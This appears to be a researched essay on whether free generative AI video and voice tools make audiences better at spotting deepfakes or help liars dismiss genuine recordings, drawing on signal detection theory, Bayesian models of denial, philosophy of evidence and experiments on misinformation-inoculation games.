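# Does public access to generative AI tools make audiences harder to fool, or help liars deny real evidence?

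## The two predictions and how to tell them apart

Generative AI tools make images, speech and video from a typed description, a photograph or a short sample of someone's voice. Media that they make or alter is usually called synthetic media. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't say or do. An authentic item is a genuine recording, photograph or true news report. A persuasive deepfake used to take skill and time, so a clear recording of an event was strong evidence that it had happened. Now almost anyone can make one, and people who study or sell the tools disagree about how this will affect audiences. Some expect familiarity with the tools to make people harder to fool. Others expect it to give the guilty an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings and to leave everyone else unsure what to believe.

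### What the public can make

*Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids* (McNeal, 2026) reported in September that anyone with a personal Google account could generate high-definition video for free. In November, Google released a newer model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds in which people speak with matching lip movements, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). *Google adds Omni 1.2 Flash to Google Vids* (GadgetBond, 2026) reports that users get three of these clips a month for free.

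Someone who wants more can pay for it. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) calculates from Google's price page that software developers pay about seven cents per second of video at ordinary screen quality, or $1.04 for 15 seconds. The sharpest setting costs about three times as much. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced on Google's behalf a 30% price cut from the previous version.

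*Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes* (Rakt, 2026) describes a model from the speech company ElevenLabs that can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio. People can make still pictures on sites such as OpenArt's *AI Art Generator*, which offers more than 100 image, video and music models and is free to start using.

The large services do set limits. Google's video editor lets a user build a talking avatar from one selfie and a short voice recording, but only in the account holder's own likeness (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*). Some companies also attach a provenance record, which is signed data or a watermark that shows where a file came from and how it was changed. OpenAI put watermarks, moderation and likeness controls into Sora, the video app it launched in autumn 2025, but NPR (2025) found users already getting round some of the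 safeguards. Such limits also depend on a company controlling access to the tool. *Cloner une voix depuis son PC n'a jamais été aussi simple !* (Duc, 2026) describes a free, open-source program that clones voices on a home computer, where no company sees the request.

### The case that access protects

OpenAI's leaders argued publicly for letting people use such tools early. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the release of Sora in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He expected that the world would very soon have to deal with video models "that can deepfake anyone", and thought it important "to give society a taste of what's coming". He said society and technology "have to co-evolve", and that a company cannot hold a technology back and then drop it on the public at the end.

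A company could also prepare people by telling them what is coming, so the argument needs a reason to release the technology. In The Verge's report *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, Altman said that people pay no attention when OpenAI talks about its technology, only when it releases it. He knew of no way to soften the coming difficulties except to "get the world to experience it". Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, gave a similar reason in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He said OpenAI releases its models in steps to avoid "dropping bombshells on the world", and so that people know what is possible and can start to work out rules for it.

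This is the basis of what can be called the protection prediction, that the more people use or see these tools, the harder they are to deceive. It goes somewhat beyond what Altman and Peebles claimed, because they spoke of awareness, adjustment and rules, and a person can know that deepfakes exist and still be unable to recognize one. Altman supported his claim with an analogy to ChatGPT, whose release made people who had dismissed AI take it seriously. That is a reason to expect more attention to AI, but experiments are needed to show whether attention makes people better at detecting fakes. Altman also gave other reasons for the release in the same answer, including that people loved the product and that it would help OpenAI's research.

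OpenAI has since left this field, announcing the end of Sora in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the app and website would close on 26 April and that developer access would end on 24 September. Other companies' tools still provide the exposure that Altman wanted.

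### The case that access helps liars

Much of the early criticism of Sora was about deception. A critic told NPR that an inflammatory rumour could now become "believable video proof", and that most people would lack the training or tools to tell the difference. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit Public Citizen had demanded that OpenAI withdraw the model from the public, while advocacy groups and academics were raising alarms about realistic deepfakes and sexual or other images made without consent.

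Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, thinks that deception is the smaller problem. In an interview for Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, Persily said that the main harm will not come from people "duped by something that is AI generated". The greater worry is that bad actors can dismiss something real as one more deepfake. The benefit that a person gains by falsely calling true, damaging evidence fake has a name, the liar's dividend. It grows, if the worry is right, as the public learns how easy faking has become, because the excuse then sounds more plausible. (Formal models of when such a denial pays come in the next section.)

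A related fear is that people will come to doubt real evidence even when no liar disputes it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. This is called generalized distrust, meaning lower belief in all items or sources, including authentic ones. Transformer's *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* makes the political version of the argument, citing Hannah Arendt's warning that a ruler can do as he pleases with a people that "no longer can believe anything". Even a host of Sequoia Capital's interview with the Sora team, after promising listeners that the conversation was real, added "but we don't know how to prove that to you".

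The denial prediction consists of the liar's dividend and generalized distrust. It could hold alongside the protection prediction, because the same public might reject more fakes than before and also more authentic recordings. The question would then be which change is larger and which matters more.

### Access, warnings and training

The comparison with a vaccine comes from psychology. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes inoculation as having two parts. The researcher first warns people that they are about to meet misleading information, then shows them an example together with a refutation. Meeting the falsehood in this weakened form is meant to help them resist the full-strength version later. Prebunking is the broader word for any warning or refutation that people get before the false content reaches them (debunking comes after), and inoculation is the form of it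 that researchers have studied most.

Video generators aren't designed to provide either part. They return a clip without warning users that somebody may try to deceive them with one like it, or explaining what would give such a clip away. Making a fake could plausibly serve as a weakened example, since the maker knows the result is false, but the refutation is still missing, and people may draw a different lesson. Someone who has made a convincing fake in two minutes has learned that fakes are easy to make, which is a good reason to suspect more of what they see but doesn't help them decide which items to suspect.

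Public discussion tends to confuse access, warnings and designed training. Access means that people can use the tools, or see what others make with them. A warning is a message that fakes exist or that a particular item may be one, such as a news story about deepfakes or a label on a post. Designed training, including inoculation, is a lesson, game or video built to teach people to recognize deception, usually with practice and feedback. A country can have any one of these without the others. So a successful training course is weak evidence that access protects people, because access alone does not provide the course. Likewise, a harmful warning does not show that using the tools does the same harm. Experiments on training and warnings are easier to run than experiments on access, because a researcher can give a lesson to a random half of a group but cannot easily keep the other half from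 knowing about generative AI.

### Skill and suspicion

If people catch more fakes after some exposure, they may have become better at telling fakes from authentic items, or they may simply be calling more things fake. The protection prediction requires the first change, while the second is close to what the denial prediction describes. Researchers can separate the two using signal detection theory.

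The theory needs two rates. A hit is a fake that the viewer calls fake, and the hit rate H is the share of all fakes that the viewer catches. A false alarm is an authentic item that the viewer calls fake, and the false alarm rate F is the share of all authentic items that the viewer wrongly rejects. (Some researchers count the other way round, so that a hit is a true item accepted as true.)

The picture behind the formulas is as follows. Every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, weak or strong. Impressions from authentic items vary around one average and impressions from fakes around a higher one, in two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The viewer sets a threshold and calls everything above it fake. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the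 point midway between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer is guessing, and larger values mean the viewer is better at telling real from fake. A positive c means the viewer is reluctant to call things fake, and a negative c means the viewer is quick to do so.

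*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) gives an everyday example of a threshold changing while judgement stays the same. After moving from Canada to Britain, Philip Higham, a psychologist at Southampton, marked a first batch of student essays to the Canadian average of about 70%, found that British colleagues averaged nearer 62%, and marked the essays again. The second marking changed the standard for awarding a given mark, but not which essays were good or poor.

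Viewers who catch 60% of fakes and wrongly reject 20% of authentic clips have a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.29, because z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The table compares them with two groups that have changed in different ways, and counts the errors each group would make on 1,000 clips, 50 of which are fake.

| Viewers | H | F | d′ | c | Fakes missed | Authentic clips rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
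| At the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 20 | 190 | 210 |
| Better discrimination | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1.87 | 0.29 | 13 | 104.5 | 117.5 |
| More suspicion only | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.07 | −0.20 | 11.5 | 351.5 | 363 |

Both groups catch more fakes than before, and the merely suspicious group catches the most. (Its slightly lower d′ comes from rounding.) But its errors rise from 210 to 363, while better discrimination reduces the other group's errors to about 118. Roughly nine in ten of the clips that the suspicious viewers call fake are authentic, which helps anyone trying to deny a genuine recording.

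The effect of suspicion on total errors depends on the share of clips that are fake. If half of the 1,000 were fake, as they might be in a laboratory test, the starting viewers and the suspicious ones would each make 300 errors, and the rise in suspicion would look harmless. The harm appears only when fakes are rare, because there are then many more authentic clips to reject. Total errors are also an incomplete measure. A viewer who called nothing fake would make just 50 errors on the original set, fewer than anyone in the table, but would believe every deepfake. How bad a missed fake is, compared with a rejected recording, depends on what the clip shows and who is relying on it.

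A study that shows people only fakes is of little use because it measures only H. In the example, it would rank suspicion above skill. Higham and colleagues point to an experiment of this type, in which people who had watched a training video got better at naming the manipulative technique in a set of statements. Every statement contained one, so the experiment could not show whether the same people would also have found manipulation where there was none.

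Including authentic items is necessary but not enough, because the scoring method can also mislead. Many researchers ask for ratings on a scale and subtract the average for fake items from the average for true ones. Higham and colleagues modelled readers whose discrimination never changed and varied only how they used a seven-point scale. The difference in average ratings was 0.997, 1.184 or 2.180, so a change in how people use the scale could look like a doubling of skill. They recommend instead the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting, and in their model it moved by only 0.019.

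The protection prediction is that d′ rises as people gain access to the tools, and F does not rise enough to cancel the benefit. The denial prediction is that c falls and F rises while d′ stays about the same. Testing for the liar's dividend also requires a narrower experiment, in which a person denies one authentic, damaging item and the researcher measures how many people stop believing it. However, as the tools produce better fakes, the two bell curves move closer together and d′ falls, even for viewers who have learned something. This is one reason the measured detection rates discussed later need dates.

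Some worries about synthetic media fit neither measure. In 2026 Ken Paxton, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered remarks that Talarico had really made, some of them reworded or taken out of context. The advertisement is a deepfake by the definition above, but a viewer who dismissed all of it would be wrong about much of what Talarico had said. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, also told Walker that voters who recognise an advertisement as synthetic may still come away with bad feelings about the person in it. A test of whether viewers can identify fakes would not detect that effect.

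## What theory predicts about denial and trust

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Their 2019 paper, *Deep Fakes*, surveyed the harms they expected from the technology. Most of these begin with somebody believing a fabrication, such as a false clip of a candidate that appears the day before an election. They listed the liar's dividend last and called it different in kind, because it can work without anyone believing a fake.

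Chesney and Citron argued that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because awareness makes it more plausible to claim that real evidence is fake. People who like the accused have a further reason to accept this excuse, since people often ignore information that contradicts what they believe. By this argument, awareness campaigns could help liars. Releasing free video tools could too, since using them may teach people what is possible more vividly than a campaign would.

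"In proportion" is too strong as a general rule. It holds if education makes people readier to call things fake without changing how well they tell real from fake. Education that also taught people to recognise fakes, or to check where a clip came from, would make a false denial easier to expose. Chesney and Citron didn't expect technology to provide that ability soon, and quoted Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, who thought software that could conclusively tell real from fake was decades away.

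### How cheap fakes devalue genuine video

The philosopher Don Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers, so a genuine video loses value even if nobody disputes it. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, retells Fallis's comparison with snakes. The coral snake is venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is a reliable sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but it is less reliable where both live, because a predator would often see the same colours on a harmless snake.

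Likewise, a video's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the video is to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) attributed the old trust in video partly to the cost and time that faking required, which kept videos of events that never happened unlikely.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose that if a minister takes a bribe, there is a one in ten chance that a video of it will surface. If there was no bribe, the chance that a fake video of one will surface is one in 10,000 when faking is hard and one in 100 when it is easy. When faking is hard, the video is therefore 1,000 times likelier to surface if the bribe happened than if it didn't. When faking is easy, it is only ten times likelier. A viewer who initially thought a bribe 50% likely would be 99.9% sure of it after seeing the video if faking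 is hard, and 91% sure if it is easy. For a viewer who trusted the minister and initially thought a bribe 1% likely, the figures would be 91% and 9%. Easy faking does the most damage to the credibility of surprising recordings, such as those that expose a respected person.

Both viewers have reasoned correctly from weaker evidence, so telling people to think more carefully wouldn't restore what they have lost. In an interview with Northeastern University, where he teaches, Fallis said that video lets people learn about events too distant in time or space to see for themselves. Most viewers have little other evidence about those events.

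Harris goes further and argues that fakes can threaten knowledge in an environment where they probably exist, even if none actually do. This claim depends on a philosophical account of what counts as knowledge, and Harris grants that the effects on what people believe arguably matter more in practice. Some people may stop forming beliefs from what they see online, and others may decide that sorting real from fake isn't worth the time.

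Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that whether people believe visual misinformation is complicated and doesn't necessarily depend on technical quality. If so, better tools may deceive fewer people than the realism of their fakes suggests. This is less reassuring about denial, because a liar only needs the audience to think a good fake was possible.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

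Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. Listeners can usually rely on this testimony because speakers who are often wrong get a reputation as liars or fools. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University, argues that the possibility of being recorded strengthens this incentive to be accurate. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop".

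Sometimes a recording corrects testimony directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks it is more important, though less visible, that people speak more carefully when they know somebody may have recorded the event. In 2017 Donald Trump dismissed the FBI director, James Comey, and hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, though none appeared. In Rini's view the hint made Comey more believable, since an FBI director would know about Nixon's tapes and so have good reason to tell the truth.

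Rini predicts a series of "backstop crises", in which a recording seems to settle a dispute until somebody plausibly calls it a deepfake. She admits that she would seriously doubt a tape of Trump colluding with Russian agents, even though she was inclined to suspect him of it. She argues that after enough of these crises, people will treat recordings like paintings, as only as reliable as their maker's reputation. Recordings could then no longer correct false testimony, and speakers would have less reason to be honest.

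The first part of this is plausible and follows from Fallis's argument, but the later part is conjecture. Rini herself calls the claims about the consequences "speculative and somewhat vague", and she offers no measurements to support the suspicion that people lie less since recording became common.

An obvious objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for decades and no such collapse followed. Rini answers that video grips people more than still pictures do, and that software can mass-produce false videos. Her better answers concern how people settle disputes. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos that had, shot from different angles. The videos were persuasive because people could assume that nobody had faked two matching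 ones so quickly, an assumption that is much weaker now. Rini also points out that people check a doubtful photograph against video of the same event, but they have no more trusted kind of recording to check video against.

### The reply from the history of photography

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at Leeds, thinks that this fear misunderstands why people could trust recordings. Habgood-Coote compares a camera to a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and on the standards they kept. Someone who watches a news clip likewise relies on a whole practice of filming, editing and publishing, in which people punish cheating. Deepfakes break the rules of that practice, as misleading edits and false captions already did. Habgood-Coote grants that deepfakes make the practice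 less reliable, but doesn't think they turn video into a different kind of evidence.

His history shows how common faking once was. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of people with supposed ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 the portrait photographer Eugène Appert faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's defeated revolutionary government. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards in the images, and set the figures against photographs of the actual streets. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. A magazine editor wrote in 1898 that "everybody" faked. Press photography became trustworthy only later, when journalists who wanted to be seen as professionals turned "fake" from a neutral name for a technique into an insult.

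So the alarm of 1869 was premature, and trust in photographs grew after the public had learned about faking. This is the best historical support for thinking that a society can adapt, but Appert's case suggests that people can be fooled before it does. Habgood-Coote thinks a public that knew little about photographic tricks probably took Appert's pictures seriously, and a historian in the 1930s still believed they were real photographs of staged events.

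Part of Habgood-Coote's reply is out of date because it relied on how poor the fakes of 2022 were and how hard good ones were to make. He described a fake video of Ukraine's president in which the head sat off-centre on the neck, and noted that a good face swap needed many pictures of the target, technical knowledge and considerable computing power. Free generators and ten-second voice cloning have since removed most of those obstacles.

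The argument about social practice doesn't depend on fakes being easy to spot, but it applies to some recordings better than others. Newspapers could stop photographers from faking because the photographers had jobs and reputations to lose. Many damaging recordings come from bystanders, leakers or anonymous accounts, who answer to no editor. Someone has to verify these afterwards by finding the original file, confirming the place and time, or locating a second witness. The argument also assumes that the audience trusts whoever does the verifying. Chesney and Citron noted that "fake news" had already become a convenient way to dismiss journalists, and people who dismiss a newspaper are unlikely to trust its reporters when they call a clip authentic.

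Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree less once these limits are clear. An anonymous clip should lose most of its value as evidence as faking gets easier, while a clip that several independent and trusted people vouch for should lose little. Trusted outlets might even benefit if trust becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer.

### When a denial should be believed

With some simple assumptions, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a denial should change an audience's mind. The numbers below illustrate the calculation and are not estimates of how common fake clips are.

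Let p be the chance that a damaging clip is a fabrication, before the person in it has responded. Innocent people always deny such a clip. Guilty people deny it with probability q. The chance that a clip is genuine after a denial is then:

P(genuine | denial) = (1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p]

The numerator is the share of all clips that are genuine and denied. The denominator adds the share that are fabricated, all of which are denied.

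If p is 1%, then of 1,000 damaging clips, 10 are fabricated and 990 are genuine. If half of the guilty deny (q = 0.5), the audience hears 10 honest denials and 495 false ones, so a denied clip is genuine 98% of the time. If p is 20% and q stays the same, the audience hears 200 honest denials and 400 false ones, and a denied clip is genuine 67% of the time.

In this model, innocent people always deny, so anyone who stays silent must be guilty. By denying, a guilty person lowers the audience's certainty of guilt from 100% to 98% when fakes are rare, and to 67% when one clip in five is fake. The liar's dividend is the difference between those two results, 31 percentage points. A 2% doubt will rarely save a career, but a doubt of one in three might, especially among supporters or in a court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

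False denials become less useful as more people make them. If 90% of the guilty deny, the audience learns little from a denial, and at p = 20% the chance that the clip is genuine rises to 78%. But it can't rise above 80%, because the fakes themselves cause some of the doubt. The table shows both effects and the result of a check described below.

| Chance that a clip is fake (p) | Genuine after a denial, half of the guilty deny | Genuine after a denial, 90% of the guilty deny | Genuine after a denial and a passed check, half of the guilty deny |
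|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 78% | 95% |
| 40% | 43% | 57% | 87% |

Suppose somebody can examine the clip using a check that passes 90% of genuine clips and 10% of fakes. A genuine clip is then nine times more likely to pass than a fake. At p = 20%, the odds after a denial were two to one that the clip was genuine. A pass raises them to 18 to one, or about 95%, so a fairly ordinary check undoes most of the damage. However, it would also fail 40 of the 400 genuine clips in the example, giving the liars who denied them a better excuse than they had before.

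The check can't depend on how the clip looks, because a good fake also looks real. Dashti (2026) notes in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, that a documented chain of custody shows only that nobody has altered a file since investigators collected it. Showing that the file was authentic when somebody first uploaded it requires corroboration, such as satellite images, weather data or witnesses.

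The formula leaves out another reason to deny. Dashti, a legal scholar at the University of Tehran, points out that a denial may be useful even if it persuades no judge, because it can delay a case and force the other side to pay for experts. Saying that a video might be fake also costs almost nothing. Dashti proposes requiring a party who wants a closer examination to give a concrete reason for doubting the particular item. In the model, this would make false denials harder and so reduce q, without requiring an accused person to prove that the video is fake.

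The model also assumes that everyone in the audience has the same p. Real audiences disagree, and a politician's supporters may start with a much higher p for a damaging clip than opponents do. A denial could then work well on the supporters and not at all on anybody else.

### Would restricting the tools help?

In the formula, p is the share of fakes the audience believes exists, which can differ from the real share. Wanting a low p therefore doesn't by itself justify governments or companies keeping the tools from the public. Restriction might reduce both the believed share and the real one. The danger is that audiences come to believe there are almost no fakes while a few capable actors go on making them.

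Suppose that only intelligence services and a few skilled criminals can make good deepfakes, and the public thinks that one damaging clip in 1,000 is fabricated. With q at 0.5, people who hear a denial will still be 99.8% sure that the clip is genuine. But these groups choose when to release their fakes, and perhaps half of the damaging clips that surface just before a close vote are theirs. Only a third of the denied clips would then be genuine, yet the public, still assuming that one in 1,000 is fabricated, would probably disbelieve the innocent victims. Rini thought it safe to assume that several well-funded intelligence services were developing their own deepfake technology, and asked whether the public would know if they had already used it. Appert similarly had a rare skill in 1871 and an audience that didn't suspect it.

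Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose 1% of clips are fake, but the public, after years of alarming news, believes 20% are. Of the 505 clips that people deny, 495 are genuine, but the audience gives each denied clip only a 67% chance of being genuine. Viewers who want to be 75% sure before they blame anyone would excuse all 495 guilty people. With an accurate belief, they would blame those 495, but also the 10 innocent people. Which outcome is worse depends on how bad it is to blame an innocent person, but accurate beliefs and a good check reduce both kinds of error.

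This is the soundest theoretical argument for letting people see what the tools can do. But it supports giving people accurate beliefs, and wide access is only one way to do that. A government could restrict the tools and still tell people that fakes exist. Wide access also increases the number of fakes, so the public has to become more suspicious just to stay accurate. Fallis's argument implies that every genuine recording then becomes weaker evidence.

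Restricting access to deepfake tools may not be possible anyway. Chesney and Citron argued in 2019 that the technology was sure to spread, because making a deepfake requires knowledge but no scarce material like plutonium. They opposed an outright ban because it would cover harmless edits and could expose people who parody politicians to prosecution. Habgood-Coote is more hopeful about partial measures, and suggests that taking down open-source tools and banning forums on mainstream sites might reduce the number of realistic deepfakes more cheaply than detection software would. Such measures would mostly stop casual users, and would do much less about the skilled, well-funded fakers on whom the argument against restriction depends. Stopping casual users may still be worth doing for other reasons. Rini reports that 96% of the roughly 15,000 deepfakes the security firm Deeptrace found online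 in 2019 were pornographic.

### When falsehood is rare

Suspicion does more harm when falsehood is rarer, in news generally as well as in video clips. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) measured this in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* by simulating 1,000 news readers. They assumed that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, meaning news from sources known for false or misleading stories. The simulated readers accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, rates taken from experiments. The score for the whole public is the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted.

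At the start the score is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5. If readers stopped believing misinformation altogether, it would rise by 1.5 points, to 57. Each percentage point of extra belief in reliable news adds 0.95, so raising that belief from 60% to about 61.6% would have the same effect. Acerbi and colleagues also find that a small increase is enough, but they put it at one percentage point. The difference probably arises because their simulated readers' acceptance rates vary around an average but can't fall below zero, so some readers still believe some misinformation even when the average is set to zero.

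Awareness campaigns can also leave the public worse informed if they reduce belief in reliable news. With 95 reliable items for every five unreliable ones, a point of belief in reliable news counts 19 times as much as a point of disbelief in misinformation. A warning that cut belief in misinformation from 30% to 20% would add 0.5 points to the score. If it also cut belief in reliable news from 60% to 59%, the score would lose 0.95 points, more than it had gained. Acerbi and colleagues therefore urge anyone who teaches scepticism to check that it doesn't spread to reliable news.

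They also tested whether misinformation might do more harm indirectly, by making people trust reliable news less. Even when they made this effect 100 times as strong as the opposite one, small gains in belief in reliable news still did more good than eliminating belief in misinformation.

The weakest assumption is that every item counts equally. One false report about a vaccine or a massacre could do more harm than many dull, accurate stories do good. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) cite research on the harm misinformation may do to individuals and societies, including its effects on health behaviour. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report can counter any false one, so the benefit of believing the first should equal the harm of believing the second. That would be convincing if both reports reached the same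 people, but Rini notes that corrections rarely reach as many people as the fakes they correct.

The 5% figure also calls for caution because it comes from studies done before the current generators existed, mostly in the United States and Europe. It leaves out people's own posts, group chats and memes, where a synthetic clip may well spread first. It also describes news in general, and the share of fakes could be far higher among disputed recordings. If a third of the damaging clips from anonymous accounts in a bitter election were fakes, a warning that lowered belief in the genuine clips by one point would only have to lower belief in the fakes by two points to break even, so a fairly blunt warning could do more good than harm.

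## Experiments on inoculation against misinformation in general

Psychologists have often tested whether a lesson can lower belief in false items without lowering belief in true ones, mostly using written headlines and posts. The lesson is usually a form of inoculation. William McGuire, who developed inoculation theory in the 1960s, tried to protect people's existing attitudes by exposing them to weakened arguments against those attitudes. The current version teaches people the techniques that makers of misinformation use, in the hope that they will resist misinformation on any subject.

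### Games and videos

The best-known lesson of this kind is Bad News, a browser game developed by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe the game in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers by choosing which false stories to publish. Each choice changes a follower meter and a credibility meter, and the player loses if credibility reaches zero. To win, the player has to use six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

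The game Bad News takes about 15 minutes to play. Another game, Go Viral!, takes about five, covers only Covid-19 and teaches three techniques (fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories). By the end of 2022, people had played Bad News more than a million times, and Go Viral! had the support of the World Health Organization and the UK Cabinet Office.

Playing Bad News resembles using a video generator in that the player makes deceptive material. But Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that the game also explains why each technique is misleading.

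Inoculation videos are shorter than the games and usually focus on one technique. The makers of one series chose fictitious, humorous examples with no political content so that viewers wouldn't become defensive. Researchers have also tried such videos on social media. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study on Instagram.

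Researchers measure a game's effect by asking people to rate the reliability of true and false posts from 1 to 7. (Studies of Go Viral! asked how manipulative each post was.) The participants then play the game and rate posts again, often the same ones. In most studies, a control group plays Tetris or does nothing. The early papers reported that players rated false posts as less reliable after playing, and concluded that the game had helped them spot misinformation.

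Many of these papers include little data on true posts. In one experiment from 2020, people rated 18 false posts and three true ones, and the published paper left out the results for the true ones. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies, of which 31 reported belief in misinformation but only 12 reported how well people distinguished it from real information. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people, but its two outcomes, how credible they found misleading content and how likely they were to share it, don't involve true items.

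### The reanalysis of Bad News and Go Viral!

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for studies of fake-news games that had collected ratings of both true and false items. They found five papers with usable data, one on Go Viral! and four on Bad News. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing, and suspicion by an index from −1 to 1 that rises as people become readier to call items false. This index runs in the opposite direction to c as defined earlier. The table gives some of their results.

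| What people did | People | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, survey inside the game (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, experiment (2020) | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, same experiment | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, more ambiguous posts (2020) | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
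| Bad News, less ambiguous posts (2020) | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Go Viral!, survey inside the game (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Suspicion clearly rose in every group of players except those who rated the less ambiguous posts, while discrimination barely changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled all the experiments and compared players with control groups. The games raised suspicion by 0.41 standard deviations more than playing Tetris or doing nothing did. The difference in discrimination was 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

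Discrimination improved a little in the 2019 study, which had an enormous sample, but the choice of items could explain this apparent exception. The two true items were that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these an average of 6.10 out of 7 before the game. They had seen the news coverage, so a game was unlikely to change their minds. The researchers had made up the false items, such as a claim that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*, so players had no such memories to rely on. If the game simply made people doubt whatever they weren't sure of, belief would fall only for the false items, which would look like better discrimination.

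The 2020 experiment with 96 players used true items that were about as obscure as the false ones, such as the Super Bowl's overnight television ratings hitting a ten-year low. With these items, players became more suspicious but did not get significantly better at telling true from false.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also explain why researchers who compare average ratings can mistake suspicion for skill. The relation between the two error rates is curved, so changing the threshold usually moves them by different amounts. Suppose a reader accepts 97.7% of true posts and 50% of false ones, which is a d′ of 2. If the reader becomes stricter by half a standard deviation but no more skilled, acceptance falls to 93.3% for true posts and 30.9% for false ones. Belief in false posts has dropped by 19 percentage points and belief in true ones by only four, which looks like an improvement in skill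 even though d′ is still 2.

The reanalysis gives stronger evidence that suspicion rose than that discrimination didn't. Several of the experiments had only two or three true items, which makes each person's score very noisy. Calculated from the published test statistic, the 95% range for the pooled difference in discrimination is about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so the games could have taught a modest amount of skill without this analysis detecting it.

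Some of the original researchers had already raised concerns about the shortage of true items. In a supplement, Maertens (2020) reports that 58 players' average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 after they played Bad News. Maertens calls this measure unreliable because it used so few items, and mentions a related study in which ratings of real news rose. Three true items are too few to prove that the game does harm or to show that it is harmless.

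Graham and colleagues collected new data with more true items. In spring 2022, four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each ran their own version of the 2020 experiment, using 24 false posts and eight true ones. After exclusions they had 353 participants, all students. Every team confirmed the original finding. Belief in false posts fell 0.56 to 1.23 standard deviations more among players than in the Tetris group, compared with 0.60 in the original.

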